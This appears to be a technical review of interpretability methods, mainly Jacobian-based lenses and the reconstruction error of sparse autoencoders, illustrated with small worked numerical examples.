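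(g + δg)(b + δb) = gb + b·δg + g·δb + δg·δb.

The two middle terms are first-order, and the last is the only second-order term. If the gate starts closed with b = 2, opening it and raising b by 3 takes the output from 0 to 5. The first-order terms give only 2 of that increase, and the product δg·δb gives the other 3.

Averaging over contexts loses more:

| Context | Share of contexts | Weight on b | Weight on the gate |
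|---|---|---|---|
| Gate open | 10% | 1 | b |
| Gate closed | 90% | 0 | b |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0 |

The true effect of b is 1 when the gate g is open and 0 when it is closed, never the 0.1 in the linear readout. The gate determines whether b has any effect, yet its weight in the readout is zero because opening it raises the output when b is positive and lowers it when b is negative, and the two cancel. If b is independent of the gate, the readout 0.1 × b accounts for a tenth of the output's variance, which is the most any linear formula in g and b can explain.

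By design, the J-lens loses effects that are specific to one context. Attention patterns are gates of a sort, since they control how much information passes from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues tried holding these patterns constant while computing the Jacobian, and their qualitative results stayed the same. This doesn't show that the patterns are unimportant to the model, because effects that change sign from text to text would largely cancel in the average either way.

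The J-lens can still find a gate if the model's vocabulary has a word for it. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model has to answer A or B, either repeating an earlier choice or switching, depending on whether some news is happy or sad. According to Nanda's review, the model probably classifies the news first, then stores "repeat" or "switch" at the full stop that ends the user's message, and later turns this into a letter. Switching favours B after A and A after B, so its average effect on either letter could be close to zero. The J-lens can still detect it because it identifies the direction that makes the model say "switch", whatever that direction does to the letters. However, the lens's list of words doesn't show the rule that combines "switch" with the earlier choice.

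### Reading contents with small changes

Nanda argues that a readout of an activation's contents should leave out most later processing. The argument starts from the puzzle that the J-lens is much better than the tuned lens at showing unspoken intermediate steps, even though both replace the later layers with a linear map.

The tuned lens uses regression, which in effect predicts what the model will represent at the last layer, given that it represents basketball now. The prediction includes whatever later layers usually derive from basketball. This suits the tuned lens's original purpose. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) treats each layer as an incremental update to a prediction of the next token, and the lens decodes that prediction. A Jacobian instead estimates what the model would be more likely to say, on an arbitrary text, if it represented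 basketball very slightly more. According to Nanda, such a tiny change doesn't set off the nonlinear steps that follow when the model is actually thinking about basketball, so the readout gives the layer's contents without the results of further processing.

A small example makes the difference concrete. Let m be 1 on the 1% of texts where the model represents Mars and 0 on the others, and let a later layer compute

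red = 2 × ReLU(m − 0.5).

This gives 1 on the Mars texts and 0 elsewhere. Regression fits this perfectly with a weight of 1, so it reads "red" from any activation that contains Mars. The derivative is 2 on the Mars texts and 0 elsewhere, so the averaged Jacobian gives a weight of only 0.02, and its readout almost entirely misses the later step.

The example also suggests that Nanda's argument depends on both the tiny change and the arbitrary text. On the Mars texts, even a tiny change in m passes through the step from Mars to red, and at twice the rate that regression finds. Averaging over texts that mostly have nothing to do with Mars removes the step.

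Nanda points out that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on Gurnee and colleagues' tests comes from counting effects on later positions. Versions that count only the effect on the current position do just mildly better than the logit lens, though Gurnee and colleagues say the single-position version still looks better in somewhat earlier layers. So the choice of which outputs to include matters at least as much here as a good linear approximation to the later layers.

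### Whether the missing part is the computation

According to Nanda, higher-order effects are mostly what later layers do with the contents, so it makes sense for a readout of the contents to omit them. This does not mean that they are noise. It fits Nanda's view that the J-lens finds a model's variables but not its algorithms. Omitting these effects makes the J-lens good at finding "Mars", but it also prevents the J-lens from showing how the model got from Mars to red.

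A stronger position is that the network selects and binds concepts in the higher-order part, so a linear account misses the computation itself. Binding means keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. A readout that lists "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" would fit either a red cube with a blue ball or a blue cube with a red ball. Nanda's distinction between variables and algorithms supports the claim about computation, but it does not locate binding in the higher-order part.

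A linear method could read the binding between "red" and "cube" if the network gave "red cube" its own direction or stored "red" at the position of the word "cube". A method limited to single words in one activation might still miss it, so a relation's absence from a J-lens list doesn't establish that the relation is nonlinear. The argument that linear readouts miss selection is stronger, because selection is multiplication by a gate, and the gate example shows exactly what a fixed linear map does to it.

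### An exact linear map for one input

A third position is that the division into linear and higher-order parts is artificial. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) showed that, for any given input, a language model's whole forward pass can be written as a linear map, exact up to rounding error. In a comment on Nanda's review, Golden suggested using this to capture how a network computes its variables, not only which variables it holds.

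The method relies on the fact that most nonlinear operations in a transformer multiply something linear by a factor that depends on the input. Golden runs the model normally, records those factors and treats them as constants when computing the Jacobian. There are three kinds:

- **Normalisation.** The layer divides its input by a measure of the input's size, and Golden holds the divisor constant.
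- **Gated MLP units.** The layer multiplies two quantities computed from the same input, and Golden holds one of them constant.
- **Attention.** The layer takes a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, and Golden holds the weights constant.

With these constants in place, everything left is linear. The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, is one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's starting vector and adding up the products gives the model's final vector:

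y = Σ J⁺ᵢ(x) · xᵢ.

Golden tested this on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and other openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters. The error was about a millionth of the output's spread in standard 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth in 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output at the same inputs.

The ordinary Jacobian's failure is a poor measure of how nonlinear the models are. The ordinary Jacobian describes how the output would respond to a change, while the detached Jacobian splits up the output the model has already produced. For example, a simplified form of normalisation divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Making (3, 4) one percent longer leaves the result unchanged, so multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by (3, 4) correctly gives zero. The detached Jacobian holds the divisor at 5, so multiplying it by (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8).

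Golden's map changes with the input, so one could object that the nonlinearity has moved into the choice of map. Golden agrees that the matrices differ for every input sequence, are exact only at the input that produced them, and would be extremely different a short distance away. Transformers differ in this from the image-denoising networks that inspired the method. Those networks use ReLU layers with no constant terms, and similar inputs can share a Jacobian as long as the same units are switched on.

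Golden argues that behaviour between inputs matters less for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens. That seems to answer questions about inputs that could never occur. But changing one word of a prompt gives another ordinary input with different matrices, and the only way to get those matrices is to run the model again. In the gate example, the exact map is 1 × b when the gate is open and 0 × b when it is closed, but we can't use either map to predict which one will apply in the next context.

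An exact linear map for a single input is also easy to find, because for any nonzero vector x and any output y, a rank-one matrix can turn x into y. Such a matrix responds to only one direction. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights and recorded factors. They also have very low rank, from which Golden concludes that the model works in a very small subspace on each prompt. That is true of the matrices, but their low rank is weaker evidence about the model than it appears, since a map that has to be right at only one point never needs more than one direction per token.

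A further problem is that the exact map depends on which factor the researcher holds constant. For the product g × b at g = 1 and b = 2, the options are:

| Rule | Weight on g | Weight on b | Sum of weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Jacobian | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Hold the gate constant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold the content constant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Split the credit evenly | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The true output is 2. The ordinary Jacobian counts it twice, once through each factor. The other three rules are all exact but give the gate none, all or half of the credit, so exactness is no reason to prefer one of them over the others. Golden's treatment of gated MLP units corresponds to holding the gate constant, which is reasonable if you want to know what information went through, but it doesn't show why the gate let it through.

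The detached Jacobian still usefully describes a pass that has already happened. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", its main output directions in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B correspond to words such as "bridge", "Oakland" and "SF", and the model predicts "Golden". In a pilot experiment, Golden computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied them to the tokens of unrelated prompts and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The experiment shows that those directions affect the output, but not that the map describes how the model handles a new prompt, because a map whose outputs nearly all lie along bridge-related directions would push any prompt towards bridges.

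### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Treating some factors as constants improves the J-lens itself. The R-lens keeps the J-lens's procedure, including the average over texts, but computes each Jacobian differently. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, lists three changes: the divisor in normalisation is treated as a constant, the nonlinear factor in the activation function is too, and the two sides of a gated product each get half the credit, as in the last row of the table above. These changes affect only the gradients, not the model's activations or outputs. The R-lens leaves attention as it is, unlike Golden's method.

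The R-lens's developers were responding to noise in the J-lens's early layers, which Gurnee and colleagues had left unexplained. They suspected that errors build up as the gradient passes backwards through many layers. They tested both lenses on five kinds of prompt with a known unspoken word and checked, at each layer, whether that word was among the lens's top ten. The R-lens did better on every model except two, each the smallest of its type. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

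In some cases, the R-lens and the J-lens differ greatly. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, but the J-lens never ranked it in the top thousand.

A reading from an early layer might only reflect that "sushi" and "Japan" often appear together, so the developers ran an ablation. On 30 two-hop questions, they removed the intermediate's direction at the second-to-last token of the prompt. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction on nearly all models, and usually did so even when they removed it only in the first half of the layers. This is good evidence that early layers contain some concepts that the models use and the J-lens misses.

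The result partly supports the view that a linear readout should ignore some of what it misses. Part of the sensitivity in an ordinary gradient comes from divisors and gates responding to tiny changes, and treating that part as noise gave a better reading of the contents. But this does not show that the gates themselves are noise, and in the gate example the R-lens still gives the gate an average weight of zero.

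The J++ lens addresses a different source of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, explain that the J-lens weights every position in its sample texts equally, although some positions have very noisy gradients that corrupt the average. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The lens also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious words afterwards. They report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

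The gate example seems to call for separate Jacobians for separate kinds of context, one for an open gate and another for a closed one. But the J++ lens merges its maps back into a single matrix per layer. If its clusters separated open from closed gates and the lens discarded the closed-gate clusters, b would get a weight close to 1 instead of 0.1. That would make b much easier to see in the list, but it would overstate b's effect in nine contexts out of ten. Keeping the maps separate would avoid this, but it would require a rule for choosing between them.

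By late November 2026, there were enough lens variants that *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) organized them into a family tree. The post recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses meant to read a model's workspace, as a guide to the tasks such a lens should do well on. How much a benchmark can show about higher-order effects depends on what it scores. The top-ten measure used for the R-lens rewards a lens for naming the right word, so a lens could get a perfect score without showing anything about how the model combines the words.

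### What failed swaps can and cannot show

More than half of the J-lens swaps on countries, months, animals and numbers failed at normal strength. Many of the failures came where the original concept was only weakly present. If an activation contains little of either concept, exchanging them hardly changes it, even in a perfectly linear network, so these failures need not be due to higher-order effects.

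More swaps succeeded at double strength, but this result is just as ambiguous. A swap succeeds only if the new answer overtakes every other answer, and even in a linear network, the new answer could fall short at normal strength and overtake the others at double strength.

The directions may also be slightly wrong. Nanda expects such errors to matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. An inaccurate direction could still rank the right word near the top of a list but work badly in a swap.

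The successful swaps are more informative about higher-order effects than the failed ones. In the arithmetic prompt, replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, since the remaining step was to add 7. If the prompt had said to add 9, the same swap should have made the model favour 72. An effect of "63" that depends on another number in the prompt is by definition higher-order, and a model that can do arithmetic on new numbers must have many such effects. So the operation that uses these quantities is not linear, even though the quantities can be read as directions. Nanda also notes that concept vectors made without the J-lens, from average differences between activations, took effect in the same bands of layers, so the sequence of steps is unlikely to be an artifact of the J-lens.

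### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Everything so far assumes that the contents lie along directions, even if the processing is nonlinear. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a case where that assumption fails. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and has to keep everything it remembers in a single vector. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to read a sequence and repeat it. Some of the networks used the same directions to store the tokens at every position but gave each position its own scale.

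A two-word version shows why a linear readout fails. Let cat be (1, 0) and dog be (0, 1), and store a sequence as the first word plus a tenth of the second:

| Sequence | Activation | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dog | (0, 1.1) | dog |
| dog, cat | (0.1, 1) | cat |
| cat, dog | (1, 0.1) | dog |
| cat, cat | (1.1, 0) | cat |

The two entries always add up to 1.1, so any linear readout amounts to a cut-off on the first entry. As that entry rises from 0 to 1.1, the second word changes from dog to cat, then back to dog, then to cat again, so no single cut-off can separate the two. A network can still recover the second word by identifying the first, subtracting it and multiplying what remains by ten. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because reading them means peeling off one layer at a time.

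To show that the networks used this scheme, the researchers trained interventions that learned a scaling factor for each position and used it to predict and replace individual tokens. The smallest networks had only the magnitude-based solution, while larger ones had linear representations. This suggests that networks use magnitudes when they have too little capacity for linear representations. Transformers have less need to do so, because attention lets them access earlier positions instead of packing the whole sequence into one vector. The result is best taken as proof that a trained network can store information in a way that no linear subspace isolates. It gives little reason to think that the unexplained remainder in a large language model consists mainly of magnitude-based representations.

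### Listing every interaction

Instead of leaving higher-order effects in the remainder, a researcher can try to list them. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed the most systematic attempt, which works on the network's inputs and not on its activations. The researcher divides an input into parts, such as the words of a sentence, and runs the network with every possible combination of parts masked. Let v(S) be the output when only the parts in S are visible. For two parts, the AND interaction is

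I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none),

which is the effect of having both parts beyond what each contributes alone. Larger sets have a similar formula with alternating signs. The method also uses OR interactions, which take effect when any part of a set is visible. They keep the list shorter, because expressing "a or b" with AND interactions alone takes three entries: a, plus b, minus both.

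Adding up the interactions reproduces the network's output on every masked version of the input. A ten-word sentence has 1,024 such versions, whereas Golden's map is exact at only one input. The group also reports that most interactions in trained networks are close to zero, so a fairly short list of interactions nearly reproduces all the outputs.

The exact match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it follows from the algebra. The formula would also exactly match a network with random weights. Only the length of the list depends on the network, and it also depends on the researcher's choices, such as how to divide the output between AND and OR interactions. Many divisions fit exactly, and the method searches for one that gives few large entries.

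Another choice is what to put in place of a masked part. For the earlier function f = 3a + 2b + 4ab at a = b = 1, two replacement values give very different AND interactions:

| Masked value | No parts | a alone | b alone | a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | 16 |

Both rows add up to the correct output, 9. But in the first, a and b each appear to raise the output and interact moderately, while in the second, each appears to lower it alone and they appear to interact strongly. In this function, a and b are never 0, while −1 is an ordinary value with effects of its own. There is no obviously neutral replacement for a word in a language model's input either, and a sentence full of masks may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

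The method is also limited by the number of runs it needs. Each extra part doubles that number, so thirty words would need more than a billion runs. Researchers can group words into larger parts, but the list then omits interactions within a group. Because the method uses only inputs and outputs, two networks that compute the same function by different steps get identical lists. The list can be behaviourally faithful on the masked inputs, but it cannot show which layer combined two words or how.

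## Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

The J-lens describes activations with one direction for each word in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its list of directions, called the dictionary, from the activations themselves, and it is trained to reproduce as much of each activation as possible. Researchers can compute the remainder exactly, as a vector, for every activation, which makes it easier to study than what most other partial explanations leave out. Several groups have tried to work out what it contains.

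### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE works in two steps. An encoder computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary and sets most of the strengths to zero. A decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. For an activation x,

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c), and SAE(x) = W_dec z + b.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, z holds their strengths, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is the function that sets most strengths to zero. A direction is active when its strength is not zero. A typical dictionary for a language model has 16,000 directions, of which about 60 are active on any one token.

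Training minimises the sum of two terms:

‖x − SAE(x)‖² + penalty(z).

The reconstruction error falls when more directions are active, because a longer sum can fit the activation better. The penalty is designed to rise, because a description that uses hundreds of directions at once is hard for a person to read. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths, which also made the learned strengths too small. For example, if one direction is active, its correct strength is 5 and the penalty equals its strength a, then training minimises (5 − a)² + a. The minimum is at a = 4.5, so the reconstruction is 10% too short. Newer designs mostly avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths and need no penalty, while JumpReLU SAEs zero every strength below a learned threshold and penalise the number of active directions.

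### Why some error always remains

The error arises partly because training favors the features that reduce squared error most. Including a feature that appears on one token in a thousand with strength 2 reduces the error by 0.004 per token on average. Including one that appears on one token in a million with strength 10 reduces it by only 0.0001, so a dictionary of limited size will probably omit that feature. The encoder can also give the wrong strengths to directions in the dictionary, and part of the activation may not be a sum of a few directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise separates structure that suits a sparse dictionary poorly from errors in fitting the dictionary, and notes that researchers use the name "dark matter" for several different measurements of what is left.

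A larger dictionary reduces the error, but apparently not to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 and found that a curve with a constant term fitted the errors substantially better than one without. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives the later form of this law, for a dictionary of n directions with k active:

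L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the unexplained fraction is 0.15 + 0.10 × √(16,000/n). A dictionary of 16,000 directions then leaves 25% unexplained, one a hundred times larger leaves 16%, and no dictionary, however large, leaves less than 15%. The constant B, here 0.15, depends on k, so this limit applies only to SAEs with k active directions. Gao and colleagues did not at first see why there should be a constant, and suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise.

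A low error doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations out of known features and trained four kinds of SAE on them. Three explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. In a mathematical analysis for ICLR 2026, Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang found that standard SAEs shrink some true features and lose others entirely unless the features are extremely sparse. The reconstruction error is therefore only part of what an SAE fails to explain, because the SAE may also misdescribe the part of the activations it reproduces.

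### Whether the error is worse than noise

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the change in next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Gurnee also tried replacing each activation with a random point as far from it as the reconstruction was. The KL divergence was roughly 2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstructions as with the random points. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological" because they seemed to be systematically worse than random errors of the same size.

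In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued that the comparison was unfair because Gurnee's random points were spread equally in all directions, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. They instead moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations. In most cases, this did about as much damage as the SAE reconstruction. The damage was nearly the same at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. Lee and Heimersheim also corrected an earlier attempt at a realistic baseline, which had moved each activation towards another one. Such a move partly removes the original activation, so it overstates how much damage an ordinary change does.

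The better baseline largely removes the puzzle, but it doesn't show that the error is harmless. The difference between two real activations probably contains features that the model uses, and an error that does the same damage may contain such features too. Lee and Heimersheim also point out that SAEs trained to preserve the model's output tend to have large reconstruction errors but change the output little.

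### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear formula predicts much of the error, so the error is not all unstructured noise. They used 329 publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted each formula on 150,000 of them and scored it on the rest.

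They first predicted the error's squared length with a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The weighted sum accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation, depending on the model, layer and SAE, though they give the figure as over 90% in their summary. They also tried three simpler predictors: the token's identity, the activation's length and the number of active directions. All three did significantly worse than the weighted sum, except that the token's identity did better in the first few layers.

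Surprisingly, a weighted sum can predict a squared length. Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the error consists mostly of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE has not learned. If the SAE is missing two features, A with strength 2 whenever it is present and B with strength 3, the error's squared length is 4 when only A is present, 9 when only B is and 13 when both are. A weighted sum that multiplies A's strength by 2 and B's by 3 gives exactly these values. If the strengths vary or the features overlap, the match is only approximate.

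They then predicted the error vector itself, using a matrix that computes each entry of the error from all the entries of the activation. This accounted for about half of the error's variance, with a range of 15 to 72% across SAEs. The matrix was not just correcting for shrinkage, although reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were still about 10% too short. If it had been, the predicted error would have pointed almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual similarity was about 0.5.

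This gives an exact division of the activation:

x = SAE(x) + Mx + nonlinear error.

Mx is the linear error, and the nonlinear error is whatever is left.

### The division on one activation

Take an activation with three entries, (20, 4, 3), which an SAE reconstructs as (15, 0, 0). The error is (5, 4, 3), and its squared length is 25 + 16 + 9 = 50. Suppose that, over many activations, the entries behave like this:

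- **20:** The dictionary has a direction for this entry, but the encoder gets the strength wrong. It is 5 too low on some activations and 5 too high on others, and no weighted sum of the entries predicts which.
- **4:** This entry holds a rare feature that the dictionary lacks. The SAE always reconstructs it as 0, so the error always equals the entry.
- **3:** This entry stands for a dense component, which is present on every token and, in a real network, spread over too many dimensions for a few directions to capture. The SAE always reconstructs it as 0 too.

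The best matrix predicts an error of (0, 4, 3), and the division is as follows:

| Part of the error | Vector | Squared length | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent feature | (0, 4, 0) | 16 | 32% |
| Other linear error | (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 18% |
| Nonlinear error | (5, 0, 0) | 25 | 50% |

A larger dictionary with a direction for the rare feature would reduce the squared error from 50 to 34. The matrix predicts both the absent feature and the dense component perfectly, so it can't be used to separate them. Engels and colleagues therefore estimate the split between the two from how the average error falls as dictionaries grow.

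### What ever larger dictionaries would leave

Engels and colleagues' main evidence on dictionary size comes from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active directions. As the dictionary grew, the total error fell along a curve that seemed to be levelling off, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same as a fraction of the activation's variance. When they extrapolated both trends to larger dictionaries, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. They attribute the error above that final level to missing features, which a larger dictionary could still learn. The gap between the final level and the nonlinear error is linear error that would remain at any dictionary size.

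If the trends hold, larger dictionaries will never eliminate the error at this level of sparsity, and nonlinear error will make up a growing share of what remains. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so researchers can predict where a larger SAE will fail without training it.

The extrapolation is less secure than the measurements. The nonlinear error also stayed roughly constant in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, but it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew in four other layers of the two Gemma models, although Engels and colleagues had few SAEs for those layers. The fit also doesn't identify what causes the constant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* considers the cause unresolved and cautions against attributing it to networks representing some concepts along curves. Approximating a concept represented as a position on a circle more closely takes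 more directions, but that alone doesn't prevent the error from approaching zero.

Training an SAE on a narrower domain seems to have much the same effect as enlarging its dictionary. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On that text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. You would expect this if much of the linear error comes from features missing from the dictionary, since a dictionary that covers only medicine has room for more medical features.

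### Whether nonlinear error differs in kind

Engels and colleagues ran several tests to find out whether the two parts contain different things, since dividing the vector doesn't by itself show that they do.

They repeated the length test on each part. A weighted sum of the activation's entries predicted the squared length of the linear error notably better than that of the nonlinear error. By their earlier reasoning, this suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features the SAE has not learned yet than the linear error does.

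They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error, in a case where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear error. Its directions were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, on a test in which a language model describes a direction from examples and then uses the description to predict where the direction is active. Both differences are small, and an SAE could still explain about 40% of the nonlinear error, so the evidence fits two parts with different mixtures of content better than two parts with entirely different kinds of content.

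The linear and nonlinear parts of the error had similar effects on the model. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more than expected for its size. So researchers can't dismiss the nonlinear part as harmless noise.

Engels and colleagues had little success in reducing the nonlinear error. They tried gradient pursuit, the search method that Gurnee and colleagues used for the J-space. It chose better feature strengths than the encoder and cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5%, but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from the preceding attention layer, MLP and residual stream predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error. The current SAE's output predicted 50%, but Engels and colleagues caution that this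 may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that output.

### What "nonlinear" means here

In this work, "nonlinear" means only that no weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts the error. The nonlinearity can come entirely from the SAE. For example, suppose a network stores a quantity v along one direction, v is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and an SAE ignores any strength below 1.5:

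| v | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The best linear formula in v accounts for only 7% of the error's variance, so the other 93% counts as nonlinear. But this nonlinearity comes from the SAE's threshold, and the network itself stores v linearly and may use it linearly too.

Engels and colleagues think that most nonlinear error probably arises in this way. To check, they treated the outputs of a real SAE as activations, which gave them activations made of known directions. They then passed these through the SAE again, adding noise either to the activation, to simulate dense content, or to the SAE's output, to simulate mistakes by the SAE. The measured nonlinear error correlated at 0.90 with noise in the output but only 0.14 with noise in the activation. A similar experiment with sums of random directions did not work as expected,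 so the method seems to depend on how realistic the artificial activations are.

A representation that must be decoded nonlinearly can also end up in the linear error. Engels and colleagues expect dense content to be mostly linearly predictable, and they mention one possible kind, the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. Reading a word out of an onion representation takes nonlinear steps, but a matrix can copy the whole representation from the activation into the predicted error. The size of the nonlinear error is therefore not a measure of how much the network relies on products and thresholds.

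There is some evidence that models use the information in SAE errors. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* (2025) examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the correct verb is "go" rather than "goes". In all but the last two layers, the researchers replaced the SAE errors at the last word with their averages. The circuit's score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with everything averaged. Restoring about 25 dictionary features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal strengths raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85. This suggests that errors in earlier layers help the model compute those features.

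One commenter offered the more mundane explanation that, if only the nonlinear part of the errors matters, removing it may just produce activations unlike those the later layers normally receive. The reply was that replacing the errors with those from a prompt that needs the other verb pushes the model towards that verb, so the errors seem to contain information about the prompt. The experiment did not treat the linear and nonlinear parts separately, which would be the natural way to settle the question.

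### Adding combinations of features

Claflin (2026) proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs miss information about how features combine. In this account, a network represents both which concepts are present and what they mean together. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. An ordinary SAE adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it has no term for the combination.

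Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 directions on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then added a second component that predicts the SAE's error from its features. The component has a linear part, a weighted sum of feature strengths, and a nonlinear part based on products of pairs of strengths. For two features with strengths f₁ and f₂, the product term is v₁v₂f₁f₂, where v₁ and v₂ are learned weights. Adding the component reduced the error by 23.4%. The linear part contributed 95.5% of that reduction and the nonlinear part 4.5%. When Claflin trained the SAE and the component together, the error was 41.3% lower than for the SAE alone.

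The reduction in error does not by itself support the idea of integration, because nearly all of it comes from the linear part. If the linear part uses the same feature strengths as the decoder, adding its output to the reconstruction is equivalent to changing the dictionary's directions. Claflin accepts that a much larger SAE might learn some of what this part captures. The added components also hold about a third of the joint model's parameters, so some of the improvement may come from extra capacity.

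The headline figure for the nonlinear part, 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters, describes that part on its own. The linear part reduced the change that reconstructions cause in the model's next-token probabilities by 50.9%, the nonlinear part by 8.6% and both together by 51.9%. Adding the nonlinear part to the linear part therefore gained only one percentage point. Claflin notes this overlap and says that most of the computation on features may be of low order.

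The best evidence for combinations comes from an intervention. Claflin trained another SAE on the added component and selected a direction that was sensitive to both formality and emotion. Changing its strength shifted the scores of formal and casual words by amounts that depended on how emotional the words were (p = 0.027). The same kind of change to the linear part produced no such interaction. The support is modest because the test covered one selected direction in one model, and such directions were most strongly activated mainly by words like "that" and punctuation marks. The result suggests that products of features can affect the output, but it doesn't show that they make up much of the error.

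### Equal error, different information

An SAE's error score also doesn't show which information the error contains. If an activation has two independent entries of equal variance, an SAE that drops the first has the same error as one that drops the second, but they lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a more general version for linear probes with any fixed penalty on large weights. Two reconstructions can have the same error, sparsity and average damage to probes, even though each preserves some probe's predictions better than the other does.

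Deshpande then used this freedom to train a different kind of SAE. Its objective adds a term for the disagreement between probes fitted to the original activations and probes fitted to the reconstructions. In GPT-2 small, with 16,384 directions and about 32 active, this reduced the disagreement by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of training runs. The reconstruction error also fell very slightly, by 0.06 to 0.31%. The new SAE did clearly better on 67 to 69% of the random prediction targets that Deshpande tried, and the ordinary one did clearly better on about 9 to 10%.

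A new probe can be trained on the reconstructions, but the rest of the network has fixed weights, so reconstructions that preserve more information for the probe may not work better for the network. On ordinary text, the new reconstructions changed GPT-2's predictions slightly less than the old ones did. But on Wang and colleagues' name task, they lowered its accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points more than the old ones did. In a test on another model, Pythia-160M, probes limited to five dictionary features did slightly worse with the new SAE. Getting readable features, monitoring a model and running it on reconstructions may therefore each require a different SAE.

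### Whether the lost part matters for use

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested in 2025 whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They used the chat-trained version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking only for the number of words in a dangerous request. For the hardest test, the team used new sources of prompts, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

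The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on prompts like those in its training data and over 0.999 on new kinds of prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted that data and did well on similar prompts, but distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team had expected the opposite, because a probe with a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

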